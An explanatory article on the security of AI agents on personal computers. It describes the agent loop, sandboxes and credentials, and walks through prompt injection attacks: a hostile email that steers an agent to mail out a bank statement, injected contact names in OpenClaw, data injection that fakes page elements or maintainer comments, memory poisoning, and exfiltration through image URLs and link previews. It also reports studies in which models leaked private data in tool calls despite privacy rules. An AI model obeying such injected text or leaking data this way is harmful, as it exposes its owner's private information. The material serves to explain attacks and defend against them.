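# Prompt injection and private data when AI agents run on personal computers

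## What is an AI agent on a personal computer?

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that runs the model in a loop, carries out the actions it requests and feeds the results back to it. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. A chatbot only displays that text, while an agent can also search a mailbox, open a file, fill in a web form or run a command. These abilities make the agent useful for errands, but they also give it access to the computer owner's private information.

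Agents of this kind became ordinary consumer products in 2026, and they have two security problems. An agent reads emails and web pages that other people wrote, and an attacker can plant text in them that steers the agent, which is called prompt injection. An agent can also disclose its owner's private data by mistake, without any attacker. Both problems are much easier to understand if you know what the program does, what the model does, and whose machine each runs on.

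### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The details are specific to Codex, but Bolin says the same loop is at the core of every AI agent.

The program first assembles a context, meaning all the text and images that the model will receive at this step. The context contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools with the format for requesting each one, some facts about the machine (in Codex, the current folder and the type of command line) and finally the user's request. The program sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to run it with. For example, a call to Codex's tool for running commands on the computer can specify the command, the folder to run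 it in and a time limit. If the model returns a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another call.

The model only outputs text in an agreed format. The program does the searching, reading and writing with whatever access it has, and it can ask the user for approval before carrying out a tool call.

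Suppose someone types "find the invoice in my mail and save it" to an agent with three tools, one for searching mail, one for opening a message and one for saving an attachment. A plausible run takes four requests to the model:

1. The context contains the instructions, the tool list and the user's sentence. The model replies with a call to the search tool, with "invoice" as the search term. The program searches the mailbox and gets back, say, six senders and subject lines.
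2. The program sends the context again with those six lines at the end. The model replies with a call to open one of the six messages, and the program fetches it.
3. The context now includes the full text of that message. The model replies with a call to save the attachment in the Documents folder, and the program writes the file to the disk.
4. The context includes a confirmation that the file exists. The model produces a short message with the file's name and location, and control returns to the user.

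The user never said which email to open. The model chose one based on subject lines written by up to six different people. From the third request onward, the full text of an email by someone other than the user is in the same context as the user's instructions. OpenAI's interface labels messages by role to indicate how much weight their content should have, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. But the model still receives everything as one long sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text it processes, and prompt injection depends on that mixing.

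Real tasks can take many more than four requests. Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before handing control back. Codex sends the entire conversation with each request, so in the invoice example it sends the six subject lines three times and the body of the email twice. If every step adds roughly the same amount of text *k*, then *n* steps send *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 in total, which grows with the square of the number of steps.

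A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one request, including its own output. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the program replaces the accumulated items with a shorter list that stands in for them. Something the agent read early on can therefore remain in condensed form after the original text has been removed.

### Where the model, the program and the data are

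People tend to call an agent either "local" or "in the cloud", but the model, the agent program and the data can be on three different machines with three different owners.

Codex CLI runs on the user's computer and reaches the model by web request. If an agent built this way handled the invoice errand, the program would run on the laptop and the mailbox would be stored with the mail provider, perhaps with a copy on the laptop. The model would run in a data centre, so the subject lines and the body of the email would be sent to whichever company operates it. The invoice itself might not be sent, because a program can copy an attachment from a mailbox to a folder without putting its contents into the context. If the user had asked for the total due, the invoice's contents would have to be sent too.

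The text leaves the machine whether or not the company keeps it. Some OpenAI customers opt into an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, and Bolin cites support for it as one reason Codex sends the full conversation every time instead of relying on a copy held by OpenAI.

Calling OpenClaw, an open-source agent, "local" can be misleading. *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* (Padmanabhan, 2026) explains its appeal as a personal assistant that runs on hardware the user controls instead of a distant cloud service, but also notes that users can pair it with cloud models such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The program and its stored files are on the user's computer, but what the agent reads is sent to the model's operator with each request. OpenClaw also works with local models, which run on the user's own hardware. What the agent reads can then stay on the computer, at least until a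 tool sends a message or loads a web page.

### The kinds in use at the end of 2026

Current products divide the work between machines in different ways.

| Kind | Example | Where the program runs | Where the model computes | Data within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source personal agent | OpenClaw | The user's computer or small server | Remote, or local if the user chooses | Files, mail, chats, browser accounts |
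| Desktop app from a large company | Meta's Muse | A virtual machine in the cloud, with an app on the Mac | Remote | Data in the virtual machine; on the Mac, files, messages, calendar, notes and mail |
| Coding agent | Codex CLI | The user's computer | Remote by default | Project files and whatever else its commands can reach |
| Browser agent | ChatGPT's desktop app, when it works on web pages | The user's computer | Remote | Browser tabs, local files, other Mac apps |
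| Agent with its own cloud computer | OpenAI's dots | A cloud computer for each agent | Remote | Connected apps and, with permission, the user's laptop |

The developer Peter Steinberger and many volunteers built OpenClaw, which was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it took its present name in January 2026. It can read and write files, run programs, execute commands and control a web browser, and its owner talks to it through chat services such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counts 933 contributors to that release and describes a setup that starts from what the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an access key for a model or a model on the machine.

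Rudolph gives modest examples of use. In one, the agent watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when something important arrives. In another, the user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and sends him the answer. Even this second task combines reading private email, reading a message from someone else and sending information out.

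Meta's Muse is harder to classify than the label "desktop app" suggests. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States, who message the agent in its own app or in WhatsApp. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which holds both the agent and the user's data. A Mac version followed on 18 September. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that this version can interact with files, messages, calendar, notes and mail in the Mac's own applications. A journalist soon complained that it knew about a text conversation he had not given it access to. If the agent still runs in Meta's virtual machine, whatever it reads on the Mac must be sent there before the agent can use it.

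Coding agents need to run commands to write and change software. Codex CLI runs them on the programmer's own machine. OpenAI also uses the Codex name for a cloud version, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes tasks that each run in an isolated cloud environment with a copy of the project already loaded. Both versions use the same loop, but a command on a programmer's laptop may well have access to family photographs and tax returns, while one in the cloud environment has access mostly to the project.

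A browser agent operates web pages as a person would. OpenAI described an early one, its Computer-Using Agent of 2025, as clicking, scrolling and typing until the task is complete or it needs the user, for example to confirm the entry of login details. Broader products now do much of this work. OpenClaw can drive a browser, and Muse and dots each have their own. ChatGPT's desktop app can access tabs the user already has open. Fireside Alpha's *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch* describes a demonstration in which the app turned a folder of documents and three Chrome tabs into a slide deck in about 90 seconds. OpenAI was presenting its own product on stage, so the speed may not be typical, but the demonstration fairly represents what the app can access.

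Finally, OpenAI's dots are agents that work from cloud computers rather than the user's own. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each agent has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to watch it work, and that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. The agent keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. With permission, it can also work directly on that laptop, which makes it much more like a desktop agent. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to two of its more expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it extended them on 2 December to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

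### Permissions, credentials and sandboxes

What an agent can do on any of these machines depends partly on the model and largely on what the surrounding systems allow it to do.

An operating-system permission is a rule in macOS, Windows or another operating system that controls whether a program can use a resource, such as the camera, the calendar or a folder. The operating system enforces the rule regardless of the program's own settings. Many agents also have a settings page where the user can turn abilities on and off, but those switches work only as well as the agent's maker has built them.

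Full Disk Access is a macOS permission that lets an app read data the system otherwise protects, including the stored contents of Mail and Messages. Each app has a single switch for it in the system settings, so a user who turns it on to let an agent search their mail also gives the agent access to their messages.

A credential is something that proves to a service who is asking, such as a password, a key, a token (here a string of characters that a service issues after a login, not the fragments of text that a model processes) or a login session that is still open. Whoever presents the credential gets the access that goes with it, and the service often cannot tell the owner from a program acting in the owner's name. An agent can get credentials in more than one way. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, a program that stores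 a person's passwords. An agent that controls the user's everyday browser needs no password for many sites because, as Padmanabhan points out, it can use every account logged in to that browser profile.

A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits which files, programs and network addresses a running program can reach. Unlike an instruction to the model, it applies regardless of what text the model produces. If the boundary excludes the Documents folder, a tool call to open a file in that folder fails.

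Products described as sandboxed differ in how much the sandbox covers. In Codex, the sandbox applies only to the tool that runs commands. Users can add tools from other suppliers through a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol, but Bolin states that Codex does not sandbox those tools, so each supplier has to provide its own safeguards. Apple requires a sandbox for every app in the Mac App Store, but the Mac apps for ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI (Meta's separate assistant) are not in the store. Tsai quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who says ChatGPT and Claude are absent because they do too many things that the store's sandbox would not allow.

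## How does text in an email or web page take control of an agent?

When the agent in the invoice example opened an email, the program put the sender's words into the same context as the user's request. Permissions and sandboxes limit what the agent can do after that, but they don't affect which of those words the model treats as a request. An attacker exploits this through untrusted content, which is anything in the context that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written.

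### One sequence of tokens

Conventional software usually takes in its instructions and its data separately, but an agent's model receives both in a single sequence of tokens, as *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, explains. Only textual separators divide one input from another in that sequence, although some inputs deserve far more trust than others.

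The separators include the role labels that Bolin lists. Training teaches a model to give more authority to text with the user's label than to text with a tool's label, but no mechanism checks that it does. An operating system that denies access to a folder does so every time, whereas a trained model ignores a command in an email most of the time, or nearly always, depending on the model and the attacker's wording.

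Wording matters because models seem to judge where text came from partly by how it sounds. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the labels' effect. They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. It gave the reasoning passages an average score of 85% for being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. Inside the model, text that read like reasoning had much the same effect as text labelled as reasoning, even when it was labelled as the user's words.

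An agent can therefore give a sentence on a web page a user's authority if it reads like a user's request, even though it is labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. This result is a correlation, but another of their experiments tested the cause. They forged reasoning in a model's own style to justify harmful requests. When they had the forgeries rephrased to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Using the probes requires access to a model's internals, so the evidence on activations comes from openly released models and may not apply exactly to the strongest commercial ones.

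### A summary of the morning's mail

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail. The agent can list, search, open and send messages. Four emails have arrived, and the third includes a paragraph meant for the agent. It asks for the user's latest bank statement to go to an outside address, and it imitates the way a mailbox's owner would write to an assistant. If the attack works, the run might look like this:

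| Request to the model | New in the context | Who wrote the new text | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, tool list, request for a summary | The agent's maker and the user | A call to list new messages |
| 2 | Four senders and subject lines | The mail service and the four senders | Calls to open all four |
| 3 | The full text of four emails, including the hostile paragraph | The four senders | A call to search the mailbox for the statement |
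| 4 | The statement | The bank | A call to send it to the outside address |
| 5 | Confirmation that the message went out | The agent program | A summary of the four emails |

The attack takes effect at the third request. The context now contains two passages that look like instructions, one from the user and one from the attacker, and the model must produce a single continuation. It could mention the attacker's passage in its summary, warn the user about it or ignore it, but in this run it returns a search call. The program receives a well-formed call to a tool that the user allowed it to use, and the call doesn't record which passage prompted it. By the fourth request, the context also includes the search, so sending the statement may look like the next step of a task already under way.

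The user gets the summary they asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of attack "task preserving" and points out that checking whether the agent did its job will not reveal it. The attacker needed only the user's email address, not a password or a flaw in the mail software.

The same email can lead to different outcomes from run to run. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that users can add a warning to their request, but they can't be confident it will work every time, however the injected instructions are phrased.

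### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The attack on the mail summary is an indirect prompt injection because the hostile text was in something the agent read. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. Direct injection came to public notice first, in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to output something else instead, and GPT-3 complied, even when he warned it that the text might contain such instructions.

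A day later, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases, because in both cases a developer joins trusted text to text that an attacker can write. Within days, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers were soon making it post whatever they liked.

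In those cases the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks on a system that someone else is using. They introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker plants in material a model is likely to retrieve. They tested these attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they built with GPT-4. They argued that having a model process untrusted text it retrieves is comparable to running a stranger's code. They also foresaw attacks on assistants that read a person's mail and can send replies, at a time when few people had such an assistant.

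Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. The user normally does this themselves, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim. The injected action may also be an ordinary one, such as emailing a bank statement, which is fine when the statement's owner wants it sent. A model that refuses every dangerous question could therefore still email the statement to an attacker.

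Researchers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Willison complains that many people now use his term for tricking a model directly, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when it works by imitating a more privileged role. For an agent on a personal computer, indirect injection is the main concern, since owners have little reason to attack themselves. Direct injection also matters if strangers can message the agent, for example when its owner adds it to a group chat.

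### Where the text gets in

*Prompt injection*, a page in the OpenClaw agent's documentation, warns that search results, web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs can all carry hostile instructions, even if only the owner can message the agent.

An instruction on a web page may be invisible to the person viewing the page. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat, running in a sidebar of the Edge browser, could act on text in the open page that the user could not see. Chang and colleagues give the example of an HTML comment, a note that browsers do not display but an agent receives when it reads the page's source. The attacker has to wait for an agent to visit the page, although ordinary search engine tricks can make a visit more likely. An attacker using email has less of a wait, because they choose the recipient and the message goes straight to the inbox.

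Documents can carry hostile text in the same way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which the hostile text was in one cell of a spreadsheet. The user asked about a single customer, and the text caused the model to gather information from other customers' rows as well. Greshake and colleagues note that a user can even deliver the attack themselves by copying a passage from an attacker's website and pasting it into a chat.

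Images can also contain instructions, for models that accept them. Greshake and colleagues built an example in 2023. By 2026 the trick was familiar, and the security company Imperva could not get OpenClaw, running on a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, to follow instructions hidden as text in a picture.

Tools that connect an agent to other services bring in whatever people post there. On the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone can open an issue (a public bug report) on many projects. In another of Chang and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to deal with such an issue, and the issue's text led the agent to copy information from the user's private projects into a public one.

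Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes a less obvious route, through contact details. When a user shared a contact with OpenClaw, the program turned it into a short line of text and put that line directly into the prompt. The Hacker News reported in June 2026 that OpenClaw wrapped text from the web in markers labelling it as untrusted but did not do this for contacts. The characters that marked the end of a contact were also allowed in a contact's name, so the model could not reliably tell where the name ended and the user's own words resumed.

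An attacker could therefore send someone a contact whose name contained an instruction, and give them a reason to pass it on to their agent, such as looking up the contact's business. The phone displayed only the beginning of the name. In Imperva's test, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless script from the researchers' server that only created an empty file. The attack also worked through the full name in a vCard, a standard file for exchanging contacts, and through the label on a shared location. Imperva suspects these fields worked, while the picture did not, because models have had less training on such unusual formats. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since Imperva ran only a handful of tests on one model.

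OpenClaw fixed the problem in version 2026.4.23, which moves contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the prompt body into a separate channel for untrusted metadata. The model now gets better information about where the text came from, but presumably still receives it as tokens in the same context. The fix therefore depends on how reliably the model treats the labeled text as untrusted. Imperva saw similar handling in other personal assistants and notes that no standard governs how such objects should be passed to a model.

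According to its documentation, OpenClaw removes common imitations of role labels from outside text before the model receives it. Some software for running models on one's own hardware can mistake these imitations for real labels, so a stranger's email could appear to contain a system message.

### False data instead of commands

An attacker can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. In the mail example, the mail service supplies each sender's address, while the sender writes the subject and body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) call data like the address trusted and data like the subject and body untrusted, and they show that models often fail to keep the two apart. An attacker can write an email whose body contains text that looks like the start of another email record, with a colleague's address in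 the sender field. The mail program treats all of it as one message from the attacker, but the model may read it as two, the second from the colleague.

The researchers define the difference formally. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text. In both attacks the model receives (*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*), because the attacker can write only in the untrusted part. A successful instruction injection makes the model respond almost as if it had received (*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*), so it takes up the attacker's task. A successful data injection makes it respond almost as if it had received (*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*), so it continues with the user's task but relies on information the attacker made up.

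In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to summarise the reviews on a shopping page. The agent's program gives the model a list of the page's contents, with a number for each button. The attacker posts a review that looks like a list entry for a "read more" button and gives it the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. When the model selects that number to read more reviews, the program clicks "Buy Now" and buys the product. Choi and colleagues confirmed the weakness in three web-browsing agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which labels page elements with random strings that an attacker cannot guess.

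They also posted a comment on GitHub that appeared to contain a second comment by one of the project's maintainers. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could all mistake the fake comment for the maintainer's advice and run the command it recommended. The user had sensibly asked for only the maintainer's fix, and the attack exploited that precaution.

Defences against injected commands do little against data injections. Choi and colleagues ran both types of attack on an agent using GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated mail, banking and other tasks. With no extra defences, 0.2% of the instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the data injections. The instruction attacks were an existing published set and the data attacks were new, so the gap may partly reflect how familiar the model's makers were with each. Even so, a low success rate for the older attacks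 doesn't show that an agent can resist the newer ones.

Some false data needs no disguise. A CV can list jobs that the applicant never held. Agent phishing uses a believable request from a supposed colleague and relies on the agent not checking who sent it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave part of the problem unsolved, because false data can still end up in the details of a tool call. For example, an agent that ignores every command in an invoice will still pay the wrong account if the account number on the invoice is false.

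### Instructions that outlast the session

The attacks described so far work only while the hostile text is in the agent's context. Many agents also have a long-term memory, where they keep notes about the user for later sessions. If an attacker's text gets into that memory, closing the conversation or deleting the original email will not remove it. *MemoryDojo* (2026) gives the example of an instruction in an email that an agent saves as a user preference and then applies to every future invoice.

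Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two equations. In the first session, the user gives the agent an input *U* that includes the attacker's document, and the memory *M* becomes

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*),

where *W* is whatever process decides what to save. In a later session, with a new input *U*′, the agent's response is

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′)),

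where *R* retrieves the notes that seem relevant and *G* is the model. The attacker's document appears only in the first equation. For the attack to work, *W* has to save the planted note, *R* has to retrieve it and *G* has to act on it.

The researchers measured how often planted notes were saved, retrieved and acted on. When the model wrote its own memories, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of notes about the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For notes intended to change how an agent uses its tools, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%. Across six models, a separate program that managed the memory retrieved 94–98% of notes of this second kind when the later request was on a related topic, and 13–18% when it was not. Once a related note was in the context, the models acted on it in 60–89% of tests in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

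Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well almost entirely because few planted notes got past the first stage. With the separate program also deciding what to save, 5.5% of the action notes got into memory. Multiplying that by Claude's rates for retrieval (94%) and use (60%) gives about 3%, which matches the lowest overall success rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report for such attacks on related requests. The highest was 66%. A user whose memory already contains a planted note gets much less protection, because Claude acted on such notes more often than not.

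They also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted a note on each. This shows that the problem exists in real products, but it is weak evidence of how often an arbitrary attempt would succeed, because they had chosen attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

An agent can also come to trust an attacker's text once it is stored in memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) observes that agents retrieve memories without verifying their origin, so an agent may later treat a sentence from a stranger's document as a fact about its owner. Chang and colleagues describe a published attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised it as requested and then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer from the user caused Copilot to save the attacker's instruction, which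 affected later conversations. A defence that restricts text from untrusted sources could miss the instruction when the agent retrieves it, because its source is then the agent's own memory.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a visitor by pasting the name they type into a partly written SQL command. A visitor who types the punctuation that ends a name, followed by a command of their own, can get the database to run that command. Attackers have used login forms this way to read or delete entire databases.

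Developers fixed this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a gap for the name, and the database works out the command's structure before it receives the name. Whatever the visitor types is then treated as a value, and no combination of characters can turn it into a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that fixing the query's structure solved the problem, which recognising malicious queries never did. They see the same pattern in other old vulnerabilities that came from mixing data with commands.

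When Willison named prompt injection, he hoped for a way to send a model its instructions and its data separately. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, and it was still vulnerable. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought separating instructions from data was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture.

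A database can keep commands and data apart because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser determine which characters form the command. Ordinary language has no such grammar. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in December 2025 that this makes the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token, so web developers who expect a complete fix may build systems that depend on one. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special access on behalf of someone with less access. Developers can usually repair a conventional confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage. If the remaining risk is too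 high, he says, they should consider not using a model for the job.

Narisetty and colleagues keep the comparison but draw a similar practical conclusion from it. They argue that if nothing inside the model can enforce the boundary, something outside it has to. They and David C disagree mostly about whether the word "injection" misleads people. David C has a good case that it does, since the word suggests a bug that a competent developer can remove.

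*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves mathematically that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation between them. Models today are usually designed this way. The proof doesn't rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture, or a defence that works nearly all the time.

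Even a new architecture would face a difficulty that SQL never had, because whether an agent should follow the instructions in a document depends on what its user asked for. A database can always treat a visitor's name as a value, since a name is never supposed to be a command. Chang and colleagues use the example of a document that contains a request to send a finished report to a certain address. The agent should mention that request if the user wants a summary, but carry it out if the user has asked it to follow the document's instructions. A channel that treated every document as pure data would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from following an installation guide or working through a list of errands emailed by the user's husband.

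## How does private data leave the machine?

The theft in the mail example was possible because the agent could read a stranger's paragraph, search private messages and send email to an outside address. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. No one can yet guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in a stranger's text, but developers and owners can decide which of these abilities an agent has.

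### Why theft needs all three

Removing any one of the three abilities stops the theft, each at a different point. An agent that reads only its user's own words never receives the attacker's instruction. An agent with no private data may obey the instruction but has nothing worth sending. An agent that can't communicate outward may obey and copy a bank statement into its context, but the attacker can't see it there.

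Some tools supply all three abilities on their own. A mailbox holds private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address and can send mail. Willison says GitHub's official connection for agents also combines all three, and the attack through a GitHub bug report described earlier relied on them. In other cases users assemble the trifecta without noticing, for example by adding a file-search tool from one supplier and a web browser from another, each of which may be safe alone. When researchers report this flaw in a single product, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data leaves promptly, but no vendor can do that for a combination that a user has put together.

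| Set-up | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | What an injected instruction could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail summariser with no outward channel | Yes | Yes, from any sender | No | A false or slanted summary |
| Web researcher with no private files | Only the user's question | Yes | Yes | A misleading answer, or disclosure of the question |
| Coding agent with network access | Source code, often credentials | Yes, if it reads web pages, bug reports or other people's code | Yes | Theft of the code and credentials |
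| Full personal assistant | Mail, files, messages, accounts | Yes | Yes | Theft of almost anything the assistant can read |

How much a coding agent can lose depends on what its owner lets it access. In his collected notes, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. Preventing a mail summariser from sending data out is harder than it looks, because data can leave through features that nobody thinks of as sending.

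### The ways out

The most obvious way for private data to leave is in a message that the attacker can read, such as an email, a chat post or a comment on a public page. Messages sent only to the user can also leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could include images stored on outside websites, and opening an email made the user's computer request the images. Willison explains that these requests could carry data to an attacker, including OneDrive links that let anyone who has them download a file.

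Loading an image can leak data through its web address. When a program loads a page or a picture, it sends the full address to the website, and websites commonly log these requests. The part after the site's name can contain any text the requester chooses. If an attacker's text gets a model to put private data into an address on the attacker's site, loading that address delivers the data, even if the site sends nothing back. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that this can happen in the background, where the user may never notice it.

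Chat services can leak private data without anyone clicking a link. Slack and Telegram load a link's address to show a preview, which sends any data in the address to the linked site. PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw has this weakness by default when used through Telegram. The agent's reply can still look normal. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested attacks that used automatic link previews and found that checks of the visible output missed 95% of the successful ones.

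An agent can send private data out through a tool meant for reading. Notion, a service for notes and documents, released agents in September 2025 that could search the web. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* describes an attack in which hidden text in a PDF led the agent to collect confidential client data and pass it to an attacker through the search tool. The tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, and Willison suggested that Notion could close this route by accepting only search terms.

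Developers often respond by restricting an agent to a list of approved websites. But approving a website doesn't control who receives data there, and Willison records several lists that failed. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a general-purpose desktop agent, could reach only certain sites, including Anthropic's own servers. In January 2026, PromptArmor showed that an injected agent could upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a site where anyone can record incoming requests. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about sales contacts.

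### Data in the details of a tool call

Data can also leave in a tool call that the user wanted. The model fills in the call's arguments, such as a search term or a delivery address, and if an outside company runs the tool, that company receives them. Users normally approve the tool as a whole, without specifying which facts about them the model may put in each argument.

In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), Dong, Lu and colleagues tested whether models keep to a privacy rule when a document gives them a reason to break it. They gave each model an invented user's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked it to draft material for a product offer as a tool call. In most sessions the model also received a memo, standing in for an attacker's text, which presented the four facts as necessary for the task. The memo didn't try to give the model a different task. OpenAI's *Designing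 AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and a bogus compliance requirement fits that description.

The pressure had six levels. At the lowest, the model saw blank fields and no memo. At the highest, the memo cited a compliance manager's authority to override any instruction to leave the fields empty. The privacy rule had four levels. Dong and colleagues used OpenClaw to run one session for each combination on each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions. They counted a leak when at least one of the four facts appeared in the arguments.

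| Privacy rule given to the model | Sessions with a leak | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 | 60.0% |
| Do not send these four facts unless authorised | 14 of 30 | 46.7% |
| Do not send them for this purpose, whatever a memo claims | 8 of 30 | 26.7% |

Half the sessions leaked private data, and those sessions disclosed an average of 3.25 of the four facts. The 40 leaks in the 90 sessions with a stated rule against disclosure are more serious than the others, because a model that fills in a blank field without such a rule breaks no instruction.

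The strictest rule stopped every leak by the two DeepSeek models, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions under the strictest rule, as often as with no rule. It had the highest overall leak rate, at 75.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. Haiku's rate is probably too low, because Dong and colleagues could extract arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses, and the other ten count as sessions without a leak. Its five leaks are 36% of the 14 readable responses.

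Reading the models' replies would not have reliably revealed the leaks. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and a keyword search found no case of them discussing an exception to the rule. The researchers also looked for indirect leaks, in which a forbidden fact influences a choice without appearing in the call. They found none in 60 calls by the DeepSeek models, which offered the same product tier whether the invented user earned $75,000 or $275,000.

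This was a small test of a single task. The researchers put the rule, the facts and the memo in one prompt and recorded the proposed calls without running them, so no data was sent. The percentages don't measure how often real assistants leak data. But the results show that a written privacy rule can work on one model and fail on another, so it is unreliable.

Dong and colleagues would instead have a separate program check each call before it runs. For a piece of data *d* from source *s*, used for purpose *p*, sent to recipient *r* in field *f*, they define a violation as

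present(*d*, context) ∧ generated(*d*, *f*) ∧ ¬allow(*s*, *d*, *p*, *r*, *f*).

The model put data it had into the field without authorisation for that combination of source, purpose, recipient and field. In a replay of recorded sessions, the prototype blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed the three permitted ones. It recognises only exact values and a few conversions that its developers have registered, so a paraphrase could get past it.

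### OpenAI's check on links

OpenAI also uses a check outside the model to look for data hidden in web addresses. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites was not enough, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list would also produce frequent false alarms, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

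The system therefore checks the exact address. A crawler, which explores the public web as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads an address automatically, the system looks for it in that record. If the address is there, it is much less likely to contain this user's private data, and the agent can load it. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, then lets the user decide whether to open it.

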